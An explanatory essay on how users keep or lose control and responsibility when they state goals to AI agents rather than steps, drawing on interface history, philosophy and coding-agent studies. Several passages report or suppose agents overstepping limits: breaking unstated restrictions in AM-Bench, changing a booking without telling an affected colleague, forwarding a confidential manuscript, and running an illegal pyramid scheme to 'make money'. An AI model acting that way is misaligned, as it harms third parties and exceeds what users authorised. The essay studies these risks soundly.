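# Telling AI What You Want Instead of What to Do: How Users Understand Control and Responsibility

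## What changes when users state a result instead of the steps

In outcome-based interaction, the user states the desired result and the system chooses the steps. In the older command-based interaction, the user issues each operation, sees its effect and decides on the next one. For example, a traveller using commands might compare trains and cabs on a screen and book one, while a traveller stating an outcome might type "make sure I catch my flight on Tuesday". Generative AI, which produces text, images or code from a request in ordinary language, has made outcome-based requests common. It has also led to agents, which are AI systems that plan and take actions with tools to pursue a user's goal. In response to a request, an agent can make a purchase or cancel a booking as well as write text.

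Users who no longer choose the steps may have lost control over what happens, may only feel that they have, or may still control the part that matters. If one of the steps hurts somebody, it is no longer obvious who should be held responsible.

### From punched cards to stated outcomes

The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen (2023), in *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, divided the history of user interfaces into three stages. In the first, batch processing, which dates from about 1945, users specified a complete workflow in advance, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected the result the next morning. A mistake in the deck could mean no output at all. The second, command-based interaction, arrived around 1964 with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer at once. Users gave one command at a time and could see its effect and adjust before giving the next, so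 they did not need a fully worked-out goal at the start. Nielsen puts both typed command lines and today's windows and icons in this stage.

Nielsen calls the third stage "intent-based outcome specification". His example is a request for a pulp-magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit on an airless planet. An illustrator using Photoshop in 2021 would have needed hundreds of commands to make it, while Bing Image Creator returned four candidates in a few seconds. Nielsen wrote that this "completely reverses the locus of control" compared with commands, since the machine chooses the steps instead of the person.

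"Completely" is too strong for Nielsen's own example. He disliked the space suits and thought another round with the system might fix them, so he still chose the subject and could still reject the picture. He had given up any say over how the picture was made, and he recognized that users who don't know how a system did something can find it harder to correct. He also doubted that stating outcomes would replace graphical user interfaces (GUIs). Calling himself a "GUI bigot", he predicted hybrids in which people would still click things.

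### What is new about it

People have wanted to give computers goals since at least 1960, when the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider observed in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* that instructions to computers "specify courses" while instructions to people "specify goals". He pointed out that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a detailed specification of the route. He wanted machines that could accept goals as instructions, but the early programs he knew of did so only as a demonstration in principle.

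Databases let users state a result instead of the steps before AI tools did, for one kind of task. Edgar Codd, who introduced the relational model of data in 1970, believed that users should not have to care where or how a computer stored their data, according to IBM's *The relational database*. In 1974, Chamberlin and Boyce's *SEQUEL* described a "gradual evolution from procedural to declarative problem specification" and presented the query language that became SQL. To list the staff of the toy department, a user asks for the names in the employee table where the department is "TOY". The query does not specify which rows to read first. Astrahan, Chamberlin and colleagues similarly described System R, IBM's database system, as offering a "non-procedural" interface that isolates users from the underlying storage structures.

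People have left the steps to the machine for half a century. But a database query leaves only the steps open. It has one exact meaning, so every correct way of running it on the same table returns the same names. The user can ignore the steps because they affect nothing she cares about except speed.

A request in ordinary language also leaves part of the result open. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that when earlier programs guessed what users meant, they had a known structure to match the guess against, so a gap in the request was a temporary problem. Current systems are much less constrained by such a structure. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) write that a person who asks an agent to fix some code leaves it to the agent to interpret the task, choose the actions and decide how to report them.

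*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined how three research agents fill such gaps. The researchers removed details from benchmark questions and scored the answers against the original wording. One question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the surgery was left out, an agent wrote largely about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Some other cuts did no harm, usually because the answer still covered the missing context. Across the experiment, answers fitted the original question less well, while their citations stayed about as accurate. The agents seldom pointed out that details were missing. On the most heavily stripped questions in one benchmark, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 18% of runs and showed no sign of noticing a gap in 74%. The other two agents almost never asked.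 A user who leaves out details can therefore get a well-cited answer to a question she did not mean, with little to warn her.

### One trip, arranged four ways

Suppose the traveller has an 8:40 flight on Tuesday. She and a colleague are sharing a cab at 7:00, but new roadworks have made that too late.

If she arranges things by clicking, she looks at the traffic map, compares trains and cabs, moves the cab to 6:15 and messages her colleague. She could instead set up a rule beforehand that moves the cab forty-five minutes earlier if the expected drive exceeds an hour, unless the surcharge is above $20. Or she could give an agent a goal with limits, such as "Get us both to the airport by 7:30 for under $60, and ask me before you change any booking." Or she could type only the goal of catching her flight.

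| Arrangement | What she decides | What the system decides | What she can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicking each step | Train or cab, the time, the price, what to tell the colleague | Little beyond the order of the search results | Each option, and the effect of each click |
| Fixed rule | The trigger, the response and the price ceiling, all in advance | Whether the trigger has occurred | The whole rule beforehand, and a log afterwards if the software keeps one |
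| Goal with limits | Who travels, the arrival time, the price ceiling, what needs her approval | Train or cab, the provider, the departure time | Her own limits, any request for approval, the final booking |
| Bare goal | That she should catch the flight | All the rest, including what price is reasonable, which bookings to alter and whether the colleague matters | The final booking, and whatever the system reports |

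The fixed rule runs without her, but she made every decision in it. Its weakness is that somebody has to foresee all the alternatives, as Licklider saw with the programs of 1960. If she forgot to include a message to the colleague, the rule doesn't send one.

The last two rows look alike because in both she types a sentence and gets a booking. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured a difference much like the one between them. It gave agents 48 computer tasks, each in a fully specified version and in versions with something vague or missing, and ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools). When everything was specified, the agents completed the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 98.7%. When the request left out the restrictions, they completed the task in 77.5% of runs and kept to the restrictions in 4.7%,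 and no run did both. When the restrictions were vague, they kept to them in 46.6% of runs.

The everyday danger is lower than those numbers suggest, because the researchers made forbidden tools easily available and scored agents against rules the agents had not seen. But the completion rate barely changed, and that finding does apply to the traveller. If she judges only by whether she has a ride, she cannot tell whether the agent respected her unstated wishes.

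It would be fairer to test agents on limits they could have discovered. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) did this in *Implicit Intelligence*, using 205 simulated scenarios with simple-looking requests and hidden requirements that agents could discover by exploring. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. Newer models may well do better, but users who rely on an agent to work out the limits are relying on something the best model failed to do about half the time in early 2026.

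### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Interface researchers have had terms for this trade-off since 1985, when *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman) analysed why some programs feel direct. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a user wants and the actions a system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between what a system shows and what the user needs to know to judge whether she has reached her goal. In the paper's example of the second gulf, an operator wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank but has only a gauge of its current level. She has to watch the gauge and calculate the rate, which she would not need to do if the system displayed it.

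Outcome-based interaction narrows the gulf of execution. Hutchins and his co-authors already expected this of any language close to the user's own terms, because the machine takes over planning the user would otherwise do. The traveller types one sentence instead of using the map and the booking forms.

When she states only the goal, she also misses what the steps would have shown her. Clicking through them let her evaluate as she went, because she saw the train she turned down and the message she sent. Now she gets only a confirmation for a 6:15 cab and has to check separately whether anyone told her colleague, much like the operator with the wrong gauge. The remedy is similar too. A confirmation that read "cab moved to 6:15, colleague not notified" would close most of the gap, so outcome-based interaction can widen the gulf of evaluation but doesn't have to.

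It is hard to say how often this gulf widens in practice. Mittal and colleagues sorted complaints from a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 kinds of failure in delegated work, then asked 73 experienced users of agents to rate them. The failures these users rated as most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. The users were giving opinions on described scenarios, and the study did not measure which failures they would actually have caught. The problem is not limited to novices. *GUIDE* (2026), a study of a tool for designing AI-generated interfaces, argues that both gulfs now affect designers, who could once inspect whatever they were building.

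The gulf of execution does not always shrink, either. In preliminary research for *DuetUI* (2025), a system in which a person and an AI build an interface together, 11 of 12 participants still struggled with it because they did not understand well what the AI could do. The traveller who does not know whether her agent can move a cab has the same problem.

### What "control" and "responsibility" can mean

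Now suppose she typed only the goal. The agent moved the cab to 6:15 and told only her. She caught the flight, but her colleague came down at 7:00, found no cab and missed the flight.

*Actual control* is her ability to determine, stop or correct what the system does, regardless of how much control she feels or says she has. She had some actual control if the confirmation reached her the night before and the cab company allowed changes. *Oversight* is her use of that ability, such as setting limits beforehand, reading the confirmation or cancelling a bad booking, and she can have plenty of control without exercising any oversight.

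In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) distinguish two ways a user can experience agency, and note that writers on human-computer interaction often use "agency" and "control" interchangeably. The *feeling of agency* is the immediate, unreflective experience of having caused something, which researchers usually measure indirectly. The *judgement of agency* is what a person says, on reflection, about whether she caused it. Either can differ from the control she actually has. In an example Didion and colleagues cite, gamblers bet more when they place the bet themselves, though the odds are the same. Hutchins and colleagues noticed something similar in practised users of an awkward text editor, who found it perfectly direct because they had learned to translate their intentions into commands without thinking.

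*Psychological ownership* is the feeling that a text, program or other product is one's own. Users hardly feel it about a cab booking, but it matters more when the result is an essay with their name on it.

"Responsibility" also has three meanings here. *Causal responsibility* is how far people judge that someone brought about an outcome, and they might divide it among the traveller, the agent and the company that built the agent. *Blame* is moral criticism for the outcome. The colleague could accept that the traveller's request caused the mess and still not blame her if she had no reason to expect it. *Accountability* is the duty to answer to others for an outcome, and it comes from a role, a contract or the law. The traveller might have to answer for the cost of a new ticket under her employer's travel policy, even if everyone agrees that the agent behaved badly.

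The colleague may also complain of *overreach*, which is when an agent goes beyond the task the user gave it. This complaint is easy to settle with the limited goal, because she told the agent to ask before changing any booking and it didn't. With the bare goal, she never said where the task ended, and moving the cab was arguably the task.

*Delegation* means handing a task to another party, human or machine, that acts on one's behalf. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, define intelligent delegation as including a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability. The traveller clearly gave her agent authority to book, but it is much less clear whether the agent also took on any duty to answer to the colleague, and a definition cannot settle that. The form of the interface may still influence how people judge the question, since they rarely blame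 something they see as a tool. Johnson and Roberts, in *Direct manipulation*, a passage from a retrospective on the Xerox Star, an early graphical computer, remarked that interfaces of icons and pointers lead users to think of the machine as a tool, while natural-language interfaces lead them to think of it as an assistant or coworker.

There are three competing views of who has control and responsibility when users state a result instead of the steps. The first is that both pass to the system along with the choice of steps. The second is that both stay with the user, who sets the goal and remains answerable for using the system to pursue it. The third is that how much of each the user keeps depends on what the interface shows, what it lets the user stop, and how the model behaves.

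## The view that control and responsibility pass to the system

Few people defend the whole of this view. Interface researchers have argued that users lose control when they let the system choose the steps, and philosophers have argued that nobody can be responsible for what they could not control. The view also includes a psychological claim, that people may like vague instructions because they would rather not say what they are asking for.

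### Shneiderman against Maes

At two conferences in 1997, the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should operate their software themselves or hand tasks to agents. The agents of the time recommended web pages and negotiated prices for second-hand CDs. Excerpts from the debates appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997).

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users point at visible objects, see the effect immediately and can reverse it. He showed FilmFinder, which plotted about 1,500 films by year and popularity. When a user dragged a slider to exclude long films, those films vanished within a tenth of a second. He argued that such displays give users "the feeling of being in control and therefore they can be responsible" for their decisions.

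That "therefore" needs more support, because a person can feel in control of something she doesn't control, as gamblers do when they place their own bets. Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, from the same year, gives a better version of the argument. Users who see each effect immediately can tell whether they are getting closer to their goal, and can change direction if they aren't. They know what they are doing and can stop, which is a decent basis for holding them responsible. Shneiderman doubted that vague statements of goals would usually work, and complained that advocates of agents avoided the question of who was responsible for failures.

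He did not think responsibility really moved to the machine. He told the audience that programmers or operators cause computer failures, and that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines their responsibility.

Maes answered that people had no choice. The web was too big and disorderly to display on a screen like FilmFinder's, many users had no training, and everyone had more to keep track of. When the load gets too high, she said, "there is a point where a person has to delegate". She compared delegating to taking a car to a mechanic. She doesn't mind not knowing how the mechanic will fix it, as long as the result is satisfactory and saves her time.

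She denied that this meant giving up all control. A seller using Kasbah, one of her lab's agents, could tell it to ask $12 for a U2 album, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months. She also thought people should take responsibility for their agents, because the software runs on their behalf.

Both accepted that a user who delegates gives up some control over details, but they disagreed about whether responsibility depends on that control. Maes gave little argument for her answer. It was also easier to defend because she worked on agents whose mistakes did little harm, such as suggesting a dull web page. Her answer needs a stronger defence when an agent leaves a colleague without a cab.

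Shneiderman later added a story about the second debate, where Maes had suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and almost all his pictures were blurred because he didn't know that only the centre of the frame set the focus. Shneiderman took part of the responsibility for giving poor instructions. He assigned none to the camera, but thought Wexelblat might take some as the user and the manufacturer some for a design with too little feedback.

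Shneiderman still calls AI a tool, or a "supertool", though he now accepts a request in ordinary language as a starting point. In *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI* (2026), he proposed putting a control panel beside the request, partly to make users' responsibility for the results clearer to them. He also quoted a reply from Chirag Shah, who studies how people search for information. Shah argued that AI systems, unlike a hammer, change what people believe they know and obscure who is accountable, because people deploy them as if they had agency.

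### From operator to supervisor

By 2026, Nielsen saw the change he had announced in 2023 as a change in the user's job. He argued in *Intent by Discovery* that the user, once an operator, is becoming a supervisor, more like someone managing a chauffeur than someone driving a car.

According to Nielsen, a usable request has at least three parts: the outcome, the constraints on acceptable behaviour, and a "delegation boundary" that sets what the system may do. "Plan my Chicago trip" gives only the outcome and leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move, and whether the system may buy tickets or only prepare options. He expects much of interface design to consist of helping users express what the system "is allowed to assume, optimize, and execute".

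The traveller who typed only her goal had set no constraints or delegation boundary, but she could not easily have told the agent everything. A prompt is only a first rough attempt to state an intent, as Nielsen wrote in *Design Changing from Artifact-Production to Intent-Shaping*, and the full intent includes tradeoffs the user hasn't mentioned and failures she would find unacceptable. She may not know some of her limits until the system crosses them.

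Supervising is also harder than it sounds. Nielsen thinks that checking the work has become the bottleneck. Work is also harder to reverse once an agent has sent an email or booked a ticket. But he treats these as problems for designers. For example, he would have an interface slow the user down before a $500 transfer so that she remains "cognitively responsible" for it. He describes control moving to the system but does not conclude that responsibility should move with it.

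### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known argument that responsibility leaves the user. He started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer tells the operator how a machine will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility by switching it on. Someone who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. A technician steering a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, lacks enough control to be blamed if the rover falls into a hole.

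Learning machines are harder to fit into this scheme because they change after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined a lift that has adapted to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, which makes him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, and nobody else had enough control to be responsible either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap.

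Matthias traced the loss of control through the history of programming. One of his stages, logic programming, resembles the database queries of the 1970s. The programmer states facts and rules and lets the machine search for the answer, so she no longer controls the order of execution. Matthias thought this was not a big problem, since she can still read and correct the rules. The trouble starts with neural networks, which store what they have learned in a form that nobody can read directly. In his view, giving up control of the steps does not open a responsibility gap if people can still inspect and correct what the machine works from.

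He was writing about the people who build and operate learning machines. For someone who gives an AI system a goal, the argument becomes:

1. A person is responsible for something only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
2. A user who states only a goal neither controls nor foresees the means the system will use.
3. So she is not fully responsible for those means.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a case that fits this view. A user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent hires people through a freelancing site and sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user, who never intended a crime, is shocked to discover this. Krook finds that possibly nobody is liable under a traditional legal analysis, because the user and the developer had no criminal intent, the agent is not a legal person, and the people it hired may not have known what they were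 part of. He considers this unjust and wants the law to change.

Even if the argument works, it leaves responsibility with nobody rather than passing it to the system. Matthias (2009), in *From coder to creator*, went further and proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense. Others deny that AI has created a new kind of responsibility gap. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, reduces it to collective agency and the older problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to single anyone out. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes "agentic AI" as a myth that shifts perceived responsibility from human institutions to machines, a complaint similar to one Shneiderman made in 1997.

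### Do the premises hold?

Whether responsibility requires control and foresight depends on what "responsible" means. Matthias counted a person as responsible if she should be able to explain herself, or if others could rightly resent or praise her. One can be true without the other. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They agree that she gave up control over individual messages when she delegated. They still think she must answer for what happened, whether or not she deserves blame, because she could have taken precautions earlier, such as telling the agent what was confidential and reviewing what it did.

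This strong objection leaves the first premise plausible for blame but much weaker for the duty to explain oneself. It also requires a lot from the system, since the research leader must be able to set limits, inspect the agent's work and revise the limits afterwards. Baum and colleagues think she should hold off using an agent that doesn't allow this.

The second premise, that the user neither controls nor foresees the means, is mostly true of the exact steps the system takes. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) points out that an ambiguous request can set off a long series of actions, some of them irreversible, before the user can work out what has gone wrong.

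But a user may foresee the kind of thing an agent will do without foreseeing the particular act. Krook's user could not have predicted a pyramid scheme, but he might have predicted that an agent told only to make money would break some rule, and he could have told it to stay within the law. Such predictions get easier as people learn how agents behave. A user who knows that agents rarely kept to unstated restrictions in the AM-Bench tests can hardly claim to be surprised when an agent ignores one. Krook relies on a similar idea when he proposes strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for users who take commonly known risks.

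A simpler reply is that the user chose to delegate and fully controlled that choice. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the agent, the software that coordinates the model and its tools, a duty to protect the user from harm, but it gives the user final responsibility for using the whole chain of services at all.

This makes her responsible for delegating, but she is responsible for the pyramid scheme only if she had reason to think that delegating risked something like it. A manager can ask a human subordinate whether he sees why something matters and correct him if he doesn't, but Baum and colleagues warn that conversation with an AI agent may not change how it is disposed to act. People also delegate partly because they lack knowledge. Mateescu (2026) notes that theories of delegation repeatedly describe a trade-off between expertise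 and control. Maes, for example, hires a mechanic because he knows more than she does, which also makes him hard to check.

People also do not always choose freely whether to delegate. Matthias thought modern societies could not do without learning machines, and Maes thought overload forced people to delegate. Necessity is a poor excuse for the traveller, who could have booked her own cab in a few minutes, but a better one for an employee whose firm has installed an agent to answer more messages than she could read.

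The view is defensible only in a narrower form, which is that a user is less to blame for the means the system uses when she had no reason to expect them and no practical chance to rule them out.

### Moral distance

The psychological claim is about what people are willing to ask for. Suppose the colleague who missed the flight wants his fare back, and the airline refunds only passengers who were ill. If he fills in the form himself, he has to tick "medical reasons", knowing that he is lying. If he sets up a fixed rule, he has to write the lie into the rule. But he can tell an agent "get my money back" without mentioning illness.

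He might behave worse this way for two reasons. He neither performs nor watches the dishonest act, so it may bother him less. He can also tell himself and the airline that he never asked for a lie. He may half expect one, but while the request stays vague he doesn't have to admit it. If this is right, some people who would refuse to order a lie will still set a goal that invites one. Researchers have since tested this possibility in experiments on cheating.

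Moral distance is hard to reconcile with the responsibility gap. Matthias excuses people who could not foresee what a machine would do, but the colleague kept his request vague because he had a fair idea of what it would do. If people use vague goals this way, the second premise is false of them, and they are more responsible than someone who never thought about the means. Krook similarly argues that if someone hired by an agent suspects a crime and takes care not to ask, they may have a guilty mind through wilful ignorance. Unfortunately, the request alone may not distinguish an evasive user from an innocent one, because both can type the same four words.

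The distance may also shrink as agents become more personal. If an agent has learned its user's habits and writes in her style, she may feel that its messages are her own and be more ashamed of a dishonest one.

### What the view predicts

The view makes a separate prediction about each of four things, and it could be right about some and wrong about others.

| | What the view predicts when users state only a goal | What would count against it |
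|---|---|---|
| Feelings | They feel less that they caused the result, and say so when asked | They feel and claim as much agency as when they choose the steps |
| Conduct | They ask for or accept worse behaviour than they would order explicitly | They ask for the same behaviour either way |
| Blame | Observers blame them less, and the system or its maker more | Observers blame them as much as if they had chosen the means |
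| Oversight | They check less and stop fewer bad actions | They check as much and intervene in time |

The prediction about feelings goes back to Shneiderman, who said that users want to feel they did the job themselves, "not some magical agent". A rival idea about blame is the moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human is held responsible for a machine she barely controlled.

People who hold this view could disagree about how users would oversee the system. Shneiderman expected people to switch off systems they could not predict, as he said pilots did with automatic controls. Moral distance suggests that they would instead leave the system running and avoid looking at what it does. Failing to check may also have an innocent explanation. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) advises organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise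 to intervene. A user without these may miss a bad action no matter how responsible she feels.

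## The view that users keep control of goals and remain responsible

Programmers who work with coding agents have given a reason for Maes's position that people should be responsible for their agents. They say that a user who leaves the steps to an agent still decides what the work is for, what standard it must meet and whether to accept it, and that making those decisions makes the user responsible for the result.

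On this view, the traveller gives up little when she asks the agent to get two people to the airport by 7:30 for under $60. She no longer picks the cab company, but she never cared which one it was, and she can turn down a booking that would get them there too late or costs too much. Managers and architects leave steps to other people, and programmers leave them to compilers, but hardly anyone thinks this stops them being in charge.

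### Compilers, managers and architects

A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions that a processor can run. Programmers once wrote those instructions by hand, in assembly language, but few need to now. In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar argues that large language models (LLMs) are another step of the same kind, translating English into a programming language. According to Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), others who make this argument recall that some established programmers resisted C because it gave them less control than assembly.

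The usual objection is that language models, unlike compilers, are unpredictable. *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, on duncan.dev, quotes the software writer Martin Fowler, who could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get the same bugs but can't save a prompt and expect the same behaviour each time. Haldar, in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, replies that engineers routinely build with unreliable components. Engineers who do this also find out how often the components fail and add checks, so this reply makes the user's checking more important.

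Vando makes a better objection in *Nondeterminism's not the problem*. Even if a model always wrote the same code for the same prompt, programmers would still have to review it, because a prompt, unlike a programming language, has no defined meaning. The Java specification is 892 pages long, and programmers can rely on the behavior it defines. A database query also has a defined meaning that a request in ordinary language lacks. Programmers who never look at their compiler's output have still decided what the program will do, unlike people who never look at an agent's code.

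The manager analogy doesn't depend on the agent being predictable, since employees aren't predictable either. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) applies the analogy to his own work. When he was an engineering manager and another team handed over a service for resizing images, he would read the documentation, start using it, and look at the code only if something went wrong. He has begun to treat coding agents the same way, and it makes him uncomfortable. He could trust the other team partly because bad work would hurt its reputation, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has no professional reputation and can't answer for what it did. It does have a record of getting simple things right, but he worries that each unchecked success makes him more likely to trust it at the wrong moment.

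A manager has a kind of control that the user of an agent lacks, because employees have their own reasons to do the job properly when nobody is looking. Lacking that control doesn't excuse the user, because she can't share the blame with the agent as a manager can with an employee who ignored clear instructions. Any responsibility must fall on her, her employer or the company that made the agent.

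An architect may be the closest match. She decides what a building must be like but leaves the builders some choice of method, and she can visit the site and have bad work redone. But she also relies on builders who are accountable for their work, and she knows enough about buildings to recognise a bad wall. In all three cases, people can safely give up control of the steps because something else makes the result trustworthy, which with an agent is mostly the user's own ability to check it.

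### Who decides what in coding sessions

Consistent with this view, programmers do seem to keep many of the planning decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

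To get these figures, Anthropic had a model read each session's transcript, list the meaningful decisions, sort them into the two kinds and credit each one to the user or to Claude. The results depend on how that model interprets the transcripts, and some cases would be hard for anyone to classify. For example, if Claude drafts a plan and the user types "ok", either could be credited with the decision. Anthropic's classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but the sessions can be too long and complex for human labels to establish which classification is correct.

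The study also left out non-interactive use, in which nobody exchanges prompts with the agent. This makes up a substantial share of activity, and people presumably decide least in it. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in finding that its customers remain in charge. Even if the 70% figure is accurate, Claude made nearly a third of the decisions about what to do.

The findings about expertise seem to support this view. Claude rated how well each user understood the task by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce and caught the case it got wrong. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with about 5 for a novice. If handing over steps meant losing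 control, one might expect experts to hand over fewer of them.

Much of that gap comes from differences in the tasks, the users and the models. After adjusting for these, Anthropic found about 9% more actions per level of expertise, which compounds to roughly 40% more at the top of its five-point scale than at the bottom.

Experts also got better results. Novice sessions reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required hard evidence, such as passing tests. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code in 19% of cases, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%.

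Some of the link between expertise and success comes from how they are measured, since a user who asks for tests looks more expert and also ends up with more evidence of success. Still, people who know what a good result looks like can plausibly direct an agent without choosing its steps. That would put people who delegate because they don't know the subject at a disadvantage.

### Four programmers who keep ownership

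Making most of the plan does not by itself make someone responsible for the result. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) analysed what four respected programmers wrote in 2025 about working with agents, and concluded that all four left responsibility for outcomes with the human, however much work they delegated.

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, treats every line of AI-written code as though he had written it himself. In *A Year Of Vibes* (2025), he described his work that year as "almost entirely hands-off", and Willison (2025), in *Armin Ronacher*, quoted his estimate that AI had written over 90% of one component at his company. But he had seen an agent build a rate limiter (code that restricts how often people can use a service) that worked but had design flaws. He thought these flaws were easy to fix for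 someone who knew rate limiters but dangerous for someone who didn't. In *The Final Bottleneck*, Ronacher (2026) gives the underlying principle that if machines cannot be accountable, people need to be able to understand what machines produce.

Willison's reasons have more to do with colleagues. A programmer who submits untested code from an agent leaves the real work to the reviewer, which he calls "a dereliction of duty" in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work* (2025). Mitchell Hashimoto sometimes lets an agent make a few long-shot attempts to fix a bug. If one works but he can't understand why, he removes it.

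Unlike the others, Peter Steinberger reads little of the code his agents write, though he knows how the components fit together and thinks hard about the design. Ververs and colleagues interpret this as taking responsibility for the outcome at the level of the whole system. Their interpretation is reasonable, but Steinberger talks more about understanding the system than about being responsible for it.

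The four differ over how much of the code an owner has to read. Ronacher said he reviewed every line, while Steinberger said he left most of it unread. Willison has moved towards Steinberger's position, and by May 2026 he no longer reviewed every line even of production code, though he felt guilty about it.

Ververs and colleagues then surveyed 242 developers in August and September 2026. The sample was not representative, and most respondents worked in Germany. They were nearly unanimous that developers must be held accountable for an agent's mistakes. The survey also asked who *should* do various tasks, so the answers are about norms and may not match what people do. Among the 171 who used coding agents:

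| Task | Mainly or only the human | About equally | Mainly or only the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |
| Reviewing a change for gaps, risks and problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Implementing it and checking it with automated tools | 15% | 19% | 66% |

Most of these developers want a person to make the final decision, but many would let an agent do much of the reviewing that should inform that decision.

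### Writing the specification first

Spec-driven development puts this view into practice. The user and the agent first write a specification of what the software should do, and the agent then works from it. GitHub released Spec Kit, a toolkit for this method, on 2 September 2025, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Spec Kit takes off as antidote to piecemeal vibe coding* (2026).

GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* explains the problem with the request "add photo sharing to my app". The model has to guess at possibly thousands of unstated requirements, and the user may not discover the wrong guesses until late. Spec Kit divides the work into four phases:

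1. **Specification.** The user describes what she wants and why, and the agent expands this into a detailed account of who will use the software and what success looks like.
2. **Plan.** She supplies the technical constraints, such as company standards or legal requirements, and the agent proposes a design.
3. **Tasks.** The agent splits the plan into pieces small enough to test separately, such as a registration form that checks the format of an email address.
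4. **Code.** The agent carries out the tasks, and she reviews each change.

She is supposed to check the output of each phase before the next one starts. The traveller could similarly approve an itinerary before the agent books anything.

People differ over how long the spec should determine the code. *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering* (2026) distinguishes using the spec only to guide the first version, keeping it up to date alongside the code, and treating it as the source from which an agent generates the code. The tool Tessl takes the last approach. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) explains that Tessl's users never edit the code, but instead change the spec and regenerate the code. This takes the compiler analogy literally, so Vando's objection fully applies.

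In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how people use the method by interviewing 21 practitioners, reading Reddit discussions and examining 266 popular public code repositories. Agents usually drafted the specs. Most tool users, as opposed to tool builders, read the specs only in part or had other agents review them.

Users also specified more than goals. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of the specs in those repositories contained details of how to build the software, although the two most popular tools come with instructions to leave such details out. One interviewee's team specified the "how" wherever it thought AI was weak. People seem to know that they sometimes have to control some of the steps to get a particular result.

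Most interviewees thought specs made agents more reliable, though they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit found that working from specs took about twice as long as prompting directly, and could not show that the specs improved the code. Some of the benefit may come from writing the spec. Several people found out what they wanted by correcting the agent's draft, which suggests they had not fully decided on a goal until then.

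### Judging the result

The main objection to this view is that deciding on a goal is not enough if the user can't tell whether the result meets it. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the spec requires a session to end after 30 minutes, but the agent's code ends it after 60. The user decided on 30, but if she can't detect the difference, her decision had no effect.

Holders of this view reply that users should decide in advance how they will check the AI's work. Willison wants programmers to try the software by hand and then add an automated test that fails if someone removes the change. In *I still care about the code* (2025), a technologist at the consultancy Thoughtworks weighs how much damage a fault would do, how likely it is and how likely she is to catch it. She suggests imagining that you are on call the night your team releases 5,000 new lines of code. Users can also write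 acceptance criteria, the conditions a result must meet before they accept it. Among the people Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, most of those who set or checked such criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, did not describe verification as a problem. The researchers couldn't show that these practices prevented defects.

The view's best answer to the responsibility gap is that the user can, as a last resort, refuse to release what she cannot verify. Even if she could not have predicted what the agent would write, she chose to release it.

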